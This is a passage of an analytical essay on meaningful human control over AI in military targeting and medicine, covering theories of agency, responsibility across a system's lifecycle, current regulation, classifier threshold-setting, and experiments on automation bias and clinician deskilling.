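Soltanzadeh's own proposal still counts combinations of people and technologies as agents, but it counts their members as agents too. On this view, an agent is anything that has an impact, at whatever level one looks. The radar is an agent because it affects what the operator perceives. The operator and radar together are an agent because they affect what the commander believes. The commander is an agent because he or she decides to use the anti-missile system, and the unit is an agent because it shoots missiles down.

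Since everything affects something, he counts a thing as an agent only if its impact reaches the people who attribute agency and affects what they do. He excludes an asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way because it plays no part in anybody's life. Oddly, this also excludes an alien hermit who spends its life contemplating its own solitude, although it may have every mental capacity that traditional theories require.

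On this view, a person or technology can also gain or lose agency depending on whether others take it into account. If two doctors examine the same patient, and one disregards the ultrasound images while the other relies on them for the diagnosis, the ultrasound machine is an agent only for the second doctor, even though it produces the same images both times. Likewise, a technician with ideas about responsible product development has more agency in a company that takes those ideas seriously than in one that ignores them.

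Impact comes in degrees and occurs through what Soltanzadeh calls channels. Four of the six channels operate while a system is in use: goal setting, sensation, evaluation and action. In goal setting, a commander decides that an incoming object should be destroyed, or a doctor decides that a patient needs surgery. In sensation, radars and scanners gather information together with the people who run them. Evaluation turns that information into a basis for decisions, as when software identifies an object as a threat. Action changes the world and doesn't require intention, so a missile acts when it hits its target. Action is the only channel that every combination of people and technologies needs, since a medical team that decides on an operation but never performs it does nothing for the patient.

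People who never touch the system can still have a high degree of agency through either of the other two channels, design and regulation. Designers determine what users can do with a system and how they have to deal with it. Regulation consists of the norms that people set deliberately, from a supervisor's house rules to international treaties, and it has less effect when nobody enforces them.

### The commander who follows recommendations

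Traditionally, goal setting ranks first among these channels, and Soltanzadeh sees this reflected in the weight that criminal law gives to intent. A commander who orders a soldier to shoot down an aircraft has more agency than the soldier or the weapon. He thinks AI has changed this ranking. If a commander simply follows a system's recommendations, the system, through sensation and evaluation, has more impact on what happens than the commander who formally sets the goal, and therefore has more agency. The same is true of a specialist who adopts whatever diagnosis the software gives. Kong (2026) makes the related claim that generative AI can increasingly shape people's autonomy "upstream", while they are still forming a decision.

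Suppose the system examines a hundred tracks in one night and recommends firing on three, and the commander approves all three. The recommendations entirely determine which aircraft the battery fires on. Replacing the commander with someone equally compliant would not change the targets, but different software might lead the battery to fire on three others, or none. Soltanzadeh is right about this, and an army that understood it would worry less about who the commander is and more about who chose the software.

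But nothing would have launched without the commander's approval, so a refusal would have spared all three aircraft. Compared with a refusal, the commander's approval had the greatest possible impact. Soltanzadeh does not say which comparison to use, and he gives no common measure for impact through different channels. His ranking of commander and system therefore depends on which comparison one chooses.

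A second commander might study each of the three recommendations, find it sound and approve it, which would lead to the same launches. Soltanzadeh can say that this commander's own evaluation affected the decision, whereas the first commander made no evaluation. But the value of that evaluation depends on what the second commander would have done if a recommendation had been wrong. That question is about an ability the commander never had to use that night, and Soltanzadeh moved from capacities to actual impact to set such unused abilities aside.

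His account handles a third commander better. This commander has spent a month testing the system, found it more accurate than any officer in the unit, and ordered everyone to follow it except in listed circumstances. On the night, this commander approves recommendations as readily as the first, so someone who watched only the approvals could not tell the two apart. But the standing order is a norm set after deliberation, which is regulation in Soltanzadeh's sense, and through it the commander has had a large impact on every launch.

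### Is control one-way?

Besides objecting to tracking and tracing, Soltanzadeh argues that the concept of human control does not apply when a decision comes out of an interaction. He calls control a "unilateral" relationship, in which one side influences the other and has decision-making power over it. In his view, nobody has that kind of control over anything when the decision comes from an interaction.

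Ordinary examples of control do not fit this definition. A thermostat can control the temperature of a room only because the room affects the thermostat. When the air cools, the sensor registers it and the heater comes on. A heater on a timer, which the room cannot influence, would keep the temperature steady only by luck. A rider who feels the horse hesitate before a ditch may change course. Even puppeteers, who seem to have one-way control, say they get ideas from their marionettes for movements they would never have thought of otherwise. Latour rightly uses this to cast doubt on total control, but few people would conclude that puppeteers do not control their puppets.

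These relationships are still unequal, though each side influences the other. The thermostat has a set temperature and brings the room back to it after someone opens a window, while the room has no setting for the thermostat. The rider has a destination and can usually get the horse there despite distractions. Feedback from the room or the horse makes these corrections possible.

Soltanzadeh also makes a narrower claim, which the thermostat example does not refute. He says people are not meaningfully in control when technologies influence their decisions in ways that neither users nor designers determined. If a lamp is placed directly under the thermostat, the sensor picks up the lamp's heat, so the heater stays off and the room grows cold, even though every part is working as it should. The room and the lamp both influence the thermostat, but only the room's influence helps it control the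 temperature.

An operator is subject to both kinds of influence. The altitude figure on the Vincennes's screen gave information about the aircraft and would have improved the crew's control if someone had checked it. The label "anti-radiation missile" on a friendly jet was more like the lamp. A third kind of influence changes the goal itself, like turning down the thermostat's dial. The corrections then go on as smoothly as before but serve a different purpose. So how a system's influence affects an operator's control depends on what it does to the operator's information and aims.

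A rider can see directly where the horse is going, but an operator who supervises a classifier may have little evidence of its errors except what the classifier itself provides.

### Dice as agents

On Soltanzadeh's account, a die becomes an agent when a person throws it to decide what to wear or whom to meet. The usual concept of agency excludes the die because it has no intentions and does not act for reasons. Soltanzadeh accepts that this older concept works well for human rights, where it must not matter whether a person is a slave or a feudal lord. But he treats concepts as tools that suit some purposes and not others, and he wants one that explains how people and machines interact and can guide the governance of technology.

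Soltanzadeh's definition of agency is often a good one for that purpose, since someone reorganising a clinic needs to know what affects the diagnoses there, whether or not those things have minds. But the definition can mislead when it is applied to a question that people asked using the older meaning. People who asked whether the operator is still an agent wanted to know whether the decision is the operator's own, made for reasons the operator can recognise. "The targeting system has more agency than the commander" sounds like an alarming answer to that question, but under Soltanzadeh's definition it means only that the system's output made more difference than the commander did. A die could likewise make more difference than the player in a simple board game without taking control of the player.

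The definition also groups together things that a supervisor has to distinguish. De’ and Dattathrani argue in *The Concept of Agency in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that agency now needs to distinguish the actions of AI from those of humans and of traditional information systems. If one commander fires whenever a classifier recommends it and another fires whenever a die shows six, the classifier and the die could have the same degree of impact through the same channel, but only the classifier's output is related to what is in the sky. The tracking condition distinguishes the two because it requires a system to respond to the relevant facts.

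### Blame when agency is shared

Latour infers from his example of a gunman and his gun that responsibility for an action must be shared among everything that took part in it. This is hard to dispute as a claim about causes, but it makes less sense as a claim about blame, because a gun cannot answer an accusation or resolve to do better. Barad's idea of responsibility is forward-looking. Barad holds that possibilities for acting exist at every moment and bring a responsibility to intervene and to contest what an arrangement excludes. An engineer or an officer can act on this idea but cannot use it to identify who failed to act.

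Soltanzadeh leaves open how responsibility relates to agency. He says those who bear responsibility may turn out to be one group among the agents, or the two categories may have no necessary connection. This gap is awkward for his theory because he holds that regulation works largely by holding wrongdoers accountable. If nobody can identify the wrongdoers, his sixth channel loses much of its effect.

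Blame cannot depend on impact alone. If it did, the commander who approved three launches without reading the recommendations would deserve less blame for a mistake than one who had studied them, because carelessness had lowered the first commander's degree of agency. Officers could then avoid blame by not thinking about their decisions.

The channels are more useful for showing an inquiry where to look. In the F-18 shooting, the phantom missile was a failure of sensation and evaluation. The director's order and the launch fall under action, the automatic mode under design, and the Army's training and staffing rules under regulation. Almost nothing falls under goal setting, because the director had not decided to fire at anything.

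Once investigators have established who and what contributed, they still have to ask whether each contributor knew, or could have found out, what was likely to happen, and whether they had a fair chance to prevent it. No radar set can meet those conditions. The director may not have met them either, though the officers who cut the training perhaps did. Answering these questions means judging what people were able to understand and do, and for that Soltanzadeh would need the capacities he removed from his definition of agency.

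## The view that control must be secured through design, organisation and law

The officers who cut the Patriot crews' training had far longer to think about the consequences than the tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F-18. Defenders of the fifth view consider this normal. They argue that no operator can secure control alone, so people have to build it into a system from before its development until after its use. The tracing condition already allows the responsible person to be someone other than the operator. The fifth view adds what those other people must do, when, and under which rules.

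### Whose conduct counts in law

Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that if an operator formally supervises a system but has no meaningful capacity to influence the outcome, there may be no conduct by the operator to attribute to anyone. This matters because a state cannot act by itself, so international law holds it responsible only for what human beings do, or fail to do, on its behalf. Some lawyers think military AI is a simple matter because whatever soldiers do on duty counts as an act of their state, but for Boutin that rule applies only if there is conduct to attribute.

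Boutin looks for the human conduct that made a difference to the outcome. A soldier who uses object-recognition software while also looking at the scene contributes directly. With an air defence system in automatic mode, the people who matter are those who decided to activate it and set the limits within which it fires, because the operator has too little time and information to make much use of the abort button. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify, because the operator may reject any recommendation but often cannot assess it at the speed and scale at which the software works. Here Boutin prefers to rely on the conduct of those who adopted the system, since they had the chance to investigate its limits.

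Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. But contributing to an outcome requires much less than controlling it. A ministry that buys a battery it does not understand contributes to whatever the battery does, and the state may be responsible for any harm even though nobody in the ministry or the cabin was in control.

Boutin's argument about development partly closes this gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin thinks this duty arguably extends to AI systems that are not themselves weapons. Boutin derives "compliance by design" from this and similar duties. It requires states to build their legal obligations into AI while they develop, train and test it, and to test any AI they buy. A state can breach these duties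 before the system has hurt anyone. Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, propose the same approach for military decisions that AI influences but does not make.

Some legal principles, such as proportionality, may be impossible to express in code. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If developers find that a system cannot comply with such a principle, Boutin holds that they must stop development or redesign the system with enough human involvement to make it comply. The operator's role is then based on what the machine has been found unable to do, whereas armed forces have often put a person at the console without first working out why one was needed.

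### Planning the mission and designing the weapon

Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, distinguishes two levels of control within an armed force. One of them, the operational level, concerns how the force plans and carries out its missions. Umbrello illustrates it with Merel Ekelhof's account of an ordinary air strike on a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives the compound's coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot, who need never see the compound, flies to the area from which the bombs can reach it. Onboard systems confirm the location, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot agrees, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS.

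Umbrello denies that this pilot has meaningful control, whereas Horowitz and Scharre said that their pilot, who fires at aircraft beyond visual range, does have it. Umbrello thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on the pilot, because legal and military experts had already vetted the target and the organisation can control the strike even if the person who releases the bombs does not.

The design level comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Umbrello argues that the design and planning levels each fail without the other. Planners cannot choose a weapon sensibly without knowing how it behaves, and engineers need planners to tell them its objectives and legal limits. Umbrello therefore wants the people who plan operations on the design teams. He thinks that if both levels meet strict conditions, even a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement need not be a problem,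 because it works within a plan that people have made.

This is easier with the compound than it usually is, because the compound doesn't move and specialists could study it before anyone took off. An air defence crew has no such information about an object that has just appeared on its radar. Planners can decide in advance which kinds of object to fire on, and where, but not whether this object is one of them. Umbrello concedes a similar limit for ground-based weapons, which will often meet changing situations that the plan did not cover. For those weapons he relies mostly on design, which means the engineers must have made the weapon responsive to reasons that nobody could list beforehand.

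### From before development to retirement

In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) examine a system's whole life cycle. They argue that high-quality human agency cannot depend only on the last steps of a targeting decision, and discuss twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns that arise at different stages.

Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, describe a nine-stage version of the lifecycle developed by a research group of the IEEE, an engineering standards body. It begins before development, when people decide why they want the system, and continues through research, procurement, testing and user training. The next stages are political strategy, operational command and use in the field, followed by review, reuse or retirement.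 Some activities continue throughout, including risk assessment, testing and the transfer of knowledge between groups. These transfers often go badly because engineers tend to know little about the law of war and lawyers tend to know little about the technology.

When considering an autonomous weapon, Conn and Bode would ask who permitted its deployment and how responsibility had passed from person to person until then. They think the usual question, what happens if the weapon misidentifies a target, starts the inquiry too late and makes the machine sound like the decision-maker. They also give some conditions for blaming the operator, who must have had enough training, received data in a form and at a speed that a person can follow, and known the system's limitations. Otherwise it may be unreasonable to blame the operator or even the commander, and responsibility may belong to people at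 earlier stages.

Tests can reveal such problems before they cause an accident. In 2025 the US Department of Defense adopted a standard for "human readiness levels", which rate how ready a technology is for people to use on a scale from one to nine. A missile battery whose radar and missiles work perfectly could still score badly if crews in trials approve every label they see.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Bode's team wrote with 49 participants from several professions, defines what these measures should protect. It divides the exercise of human agency into three capacities. People must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. These capacities are close to the understanding, decision and power that control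 seemed to involve in the missile operator's case, although a person can decide in time without the decision being their own.

In a talk at the United Nations in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) stressed that the relationship between people and AI is two-sided, since relying on AI also affects the user's capacity to judge it. Schwarz would agree, but Bode treats the loss of this capacity as preventable through better practices, such as giving operators other sources to check the output against.

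Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a similar scheme for any autonomous system, drawing on work about weapons, automated cars and medicine. The scheme's inner layer contains the technology, its user and perhaps a remote supervisor. Around them are designers, trainers and the system's environment, and beyond those are regulators and society. Users improve their control gradually through experience, while designers and regulators improve it by deliberately changing the software, the training or the rules, which Calvert calls "explicit distal updating". Calvert also recommends backups for when the user and the machine both fail.

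The scheme shows who could act on a system better than it shows whether they would act well, and Calvert admits that responsiveness to human reasons is difficult to capture in it. Calvert also underestimates the problem in medicine, explaining the lack of such frameworks in healthcare by saying that a support system always has a clear human controller. A radiologist who signs off a marked scan is formally in charge, as the captain of the Gettysburg was, but may still lack effective control.

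### Who sets a threshold

One setting in an air defence system can show how the work is divided. Suppose the software scores how closely each track resembles a missile and labels every track that scores above a threshold as hostile. With a lower threshold, the software catches more missiles but mislabels more friendly aircraft.

Choosing the threshold involves a judgement about harm. If planners consider it equally bad to let a missile through and to shoot down a friendly jet, they should want the battery to fire only at objects that are more likely than not to be missiles. If they consider letting a missile through four times as bad, the chance that the object is a missile need only exceed one in five. In general, if letting a missile through is *k* times as bad, the chance must exceed 1/(*k* + 1). Engineers have no special authority to choose *k*. Political and military leaders should make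 that decision, but they may leave it to a contractor without ever realising it.

The right setting also depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. In Iraq in 2003, mislabelling one friendly sortie in 20,000 as a missile produced two wrong labels for every nine right ones. Had Iraq fired one missile instead of nine, the same software with the same threshold would have produced two wrong labels and one right one, so a label would have been right one time in three instead of about four times in five. Planners who think a missile four times as bad as a lost jet would still be justified in firing on such a label, but those who think them equally bad would not. Nobody could have found the right setting by testing at the factory, because they didn't know how many missiles the enemy would fire.

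Several people set the threshold together. Leaders decide which mistakes matter more, engineers build the score, testers measure how often it is wrong, and the commander on the spot chooses a setting for the expected traffic. The commander can revise the setting when the traffic changes, the manufacturer can release an update, and the ministry can order either of them to act. The crew may have no power to change the threshold, but may be the first to notice that the labels look wrong. Bode therefore wants operators to have ways to challenge outputs and reach the people who worked on earlier stages, and to receive records of known risks from those stages.

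Operators need to know how often the label is wrong in conditions like tonight's, which aircraft tend to trigger it by mistake, whether anyone has moved the threshold since their last exercise, and what else they can check. They do not need to know how the software calculates the score. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not. Whoever designs the display has to choose between these wordings, and so has some influence on the decision to launch.

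None of this helps much during a six-second engagement. Whoever sets the threshold for such engagements should choose it on the assumption that the crew will approve every label, including wrong ones.

### What the rules require now

European law contains a duty to design for human oversight, though this duty does not yet apply. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, described a growing demand for ethical AI, which people often took to mean human control over automation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made that demand law for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards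 "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 covers tools that only advise, since its clause on automation bias applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. However, Article 6 excludes some systems from the high-risk category if they perform only a preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. A provider might describe a filter this way, although what a filter leaves out can influence a decision as much as a recommendation can.

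*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover those used by a missile crew.

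Governments discuss weapons separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they agreed on 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A Pentagon directive, quoted in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, already requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

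The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. Three days before the Geneva decision, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged governments to secure meaningful human control over such weapons without further delay.

BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* quotes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from the draft that experts had discussed before November. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Software that recommends a target to a person who then fires does not fit that description, even if the person approves every recommendation. Bode used this kind of software to illustrate nominal control at a different series of UN meetings, on military AI in general.

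Neither set of rules therefore covers software that recommends targets. The EU's oversight duty applies to systems that give advice, but it excludes warfare, and the Geneva talks deal only with autonomous weapons. Unless the negotiators extend the talks to include such software, the best existing legal instrument may be the national review of new weapons and methods of warfare, if states accept Boutin's broad reading of it.

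### Regulators have screens too

Moving control to designers, commanders and regulators might only move the problem, because they also reason through tools. An engineer judges a classifier by its test statistics, and a commander may know it only from a summary. *Advancing lawful AI through 'compliance by design'* observes that regulators struggle to monitor opaque systems and gather evidence about them, and proposes embedding more technical controls in the systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) goes further by setting design goals for an algorithm that would steer an AI system towards compliance throughout its life, even as data and legislation change.

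Designers and regulators can be in control while relying on instruments, provided that somebody compares the output with facts established in another way. This comparison keeps the supervision of tools by other tools from being circular. For example, testers can fly a friendly aircraft past the radar with its transponder switched off and see how the classifier labels it. They know what the aircraft is without relying on the classifier, and they can repeat the flight. An operator in an engagement has no such independent knowledge and cannot repeat the event.

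An automatic compliance monitor may lose this benefit. If it was trained on the same data as the classifier, it may share the classifier's mistakes. If it makes adjustments faster than officials can review them, the officials are in much the same position as the operator they were supposed to relieve.

### Choices made before the facts

Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and prompts the operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco wants to look beyond the operator to the designers and the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas. But the designers and the planner made their choices before this situation arose, so however careful they were, they could not have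 taken these six people into account.

This is a strong reason for wanting a person to decide at the time. The organisation Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Roff and Moyes listed as an open question how far aspects of human control could be programmed into the technology.

Even so, people can allow for facts they cannot predict. The designers of Trabucco's drone set it to fire if the operator had not answered. If they had chosen the opposite default, the vehicle would have escaped and the six people would have lived. Designers can also make permissions expire, and commanders can confine a system to places where surprises are rare. When a ship is under missile attack, the crew might die if its weapons hold fire by default, so the choice of default again depends on which mistake is worse.

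Defaults and limits work only for the kinds of situation that someone has anticipated. Patients who write instructions for a future emergency face the same difficulty, because doctors may consider a treatment that the instructions don't mention. Where unforeseen situations are likely and mistakes are grave, control exercised in advance has to include either leaving someone enough time to think or not using the system there. This is consistent with the fifth view, since deciding where not to use a system is also a form of control. But it means that good design cannot always make up for an operator's lack of time.

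### Many hands

Dividing control among so many people can create what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which everyone contributes to an outcome and nobody seems responsible for it. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) describes a version of this problem in international law. The International Court of Justice has required proof that a state directed or enforced violations of the laws of war, which is extremely difficult to provide when algorithms are opaque and AI has weakened the chain of decisions. The article favours the looser test used by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required only overall control.

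Those tests were developed for armed groups that a state supports, and attribution is easier for a state's own forces. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) accepts that some military AI complicates individual responsibility, but argues that it does not complicate state responsibility to a comparable degree. This agrees with Boutin. State responsibility gives victims somebody to make a claim against, but it does not determine who inside the army must check the threshold.

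Conn and Bode answer that somebody should be responsible at every stage, and that documents should show who that was and what they knew. For the threshold, the army could name one officer who receives the error reports, can change the setting and must tell the crews about each change. That officer need not have made all the decisions behind the setting. The officer would be more than a scapegoat if they also had the power to withdraw the system.

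Trabucco is more optimistic and treats each person involved as an opportunity to add human judgement. This is right if people at different stages check one another's work independently. But if the testers assume that the commander will be careful, and the commander assumes that the testers were, an extra stage can make everyone less careful. The programmers and commander in the kind of case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe failed in this way, and more paperwork would have helped only if it had reached someone who had to act on it.

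Boutin mentions strict liability as a way to avoid some of these inquiries. A state would be responsible for harm from its military AI even if it had taken care, as lawyers have proposed for environmental damage from hazardous activities. Victims would not have to find out which of several hundred people made the mistake. States would have to agree on new rules first, and the American and Russian positions in Geneva make that unlikely soon. Strict liability would not put anybody in control, but a government that had to pay for every wrong label would have a good reason to find out who sets its thresholds.

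## What experiments show about judgement formed through tools

A planner who sets a battery's threshold assuming the crew will approve every label is predicting how people will behave, as is an engineer who counts on the crew to notice wrong labels. Schwarz predicts that operators will defer to software and get worse at judging without it, while defenders of good design expect training and better displays to prevent this. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have tested several of these predictions, mostly in medicine and programming, where it is much easier than in war to find out who was right.

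### Following wrong advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an earlier experiment on a task close to the missile crew's. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a thorough education in AI might protect an operator from over-reliance, though the participants were members of the public and no real aircraft was at risk.

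AI training did not protect doctors from errors in AI recommendations in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors the unaltered recommendations and, for the other half, inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

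Reviewers who did not know which version a doctor had seen then scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with altered ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted the chatbot, although nobody had told them to.

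Wrong AI estimates also misled radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents assessed breast images alongside a cancer-risk estimate from a language model. They chose the right next step for the patient in 126 of 150 assessments (84.0 per cent) when the estimate was correct, and in 101 of 150 (67.3 per cent) when it was deliberately wrong. The wrong estimates mainly misled residents early in their training, while the accuracy of advanced residents changed little.

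Neither result shows that these doctors would have done better without AI, because both compare right advice with wrong advice. Suppose that right advice raises accuracy by *g* points above what a doctor would achieve alone, and that wrong advice lowers it by *h* points. The comparison reveals only the sum, *g* + *h*, which for the residents is 16.7 points. But the tool improves average accuracy as long as the share of wrong advice stays below *g*/(*g* + *h*), so it matters a great deal how the sum divides. If the residents would have been right 80 per cent of the time alone, *g* is 4, and the tool does harm once more than about 24 per cent of its estimates are wrong. If they would have been right only 70 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of the estimates could be wrong before the average suffered. (This assumes that people trust a tool equally whatever its record, which they presumably would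 not for long.)

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, measured doctors' performance both with and without AI. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the team had instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. With conventional resources alone, doctors scored 75 per cent. Those who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85 per cent, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI's opinion afterwards, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

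The AI alone averaged 87 per cent in that trial, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it. Following its advice was usually sensible, so it would be odd to call that automation bias. But among doctors who saw the AI's opinion second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent, even though nobody had planted any errors.

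People also reject machine advice, sometimes rightly. Many breast-screening programmes have two readers for each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares AI with a human as the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI, because second readers were more willing to overturn it. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Although second readers were more sceptical of AI, final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent with a human. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and second readers did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

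Resisting a wrong suggestion takes time. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites an experiment by Mehrizi and co-authors in which radiologists who reached the right decision despite a wrong suggestion took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all decisions. Ten extra seconds matter little in a clinic, but a crew in an engagement that lasts six seconds does not have time for them.

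### Changes in a person's own perception

A doctor who follows a tool's wrong suggestion may still judge the next case well. But a commander whose software has marked men near vehicles for two years may come to see such men as suspicious himself. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether tools can change people's judgement in this way.

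Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad. The network enlarged the bias because the answers were noisy. When it was trained on accurate labels with a 3 per cent bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When the same bias was added to random labels, the bias was the only pattern to learn, and the network classified every set as more sad.

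Another 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer after each judgement and could change their own. Before they met the network, they called 49.9 per cent of the sets more sad. This rose to 56.3 per cent while they worked with it and 61 per cent in the last block of trials. These figures count only the judgements people made before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they were not copying it, and their own way of seeing faces had shifted. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no such drift. They changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements, compared with 33 per cent for people who disagreed with the network.

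Part of the difference came from what people believed about their adviser. Participants who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person also drifted, though less. The network's consistency probably made its bias easier to learn, and the label "AI" made people more willing to learn from it.

A tool can improve perception in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm always gave the true figure, and another overestimated it by about 25 points. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while working with the biased one raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects are small, and people picked up less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias, but each session with an algorithm had only 30 trials. Longer follow-up experiments, with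 50 people for each algorithm, produced a bias of 5.0 points and reduced error by 3.6 points.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equally large effects for both. The same kind of learning could produce both the misled commander and the radiologist who learns to see small tumours, and a person who underrates a bad influence will have trouble telling which has happened. This finding also weakens Clark's suggestion that people can keep an unconscious check on the tools they think with.

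Image generators can shift social judgements as well. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. They then showed 100 people six faces of different sexes and races and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. People who had just looked at the generated pictures chose White men more often than before, while people who had looked at abstract patterns did not.

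These experiments don't show how long such changes last, because they measured people only while they were working with the AI or shortly afterwards. People who judged faces without an adviser had lost most of their initial bias after the first block of trials, so experience may undo some of what people learn from a tool. But the commander gets that experience only if someone finds out what the men near the vehicle were doing.

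### Skill without the tool

Colonoscopy provides the best evidence on whether people lose a skill when they use AI regularly. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised that share by 8.1 percentage points.

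*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI software after they had begun using it. Four Polish clinics introduced the software at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed both sets. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

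That is a large fall for such experienced doctors, but they were not randomly assigned to use AI or avoid it. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes in the clinics could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same.

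Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

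| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors clearly did better with the software, but the experienced doctors gained nothing from it. Some of the experienced doctors disliked the sound it made, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to use it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

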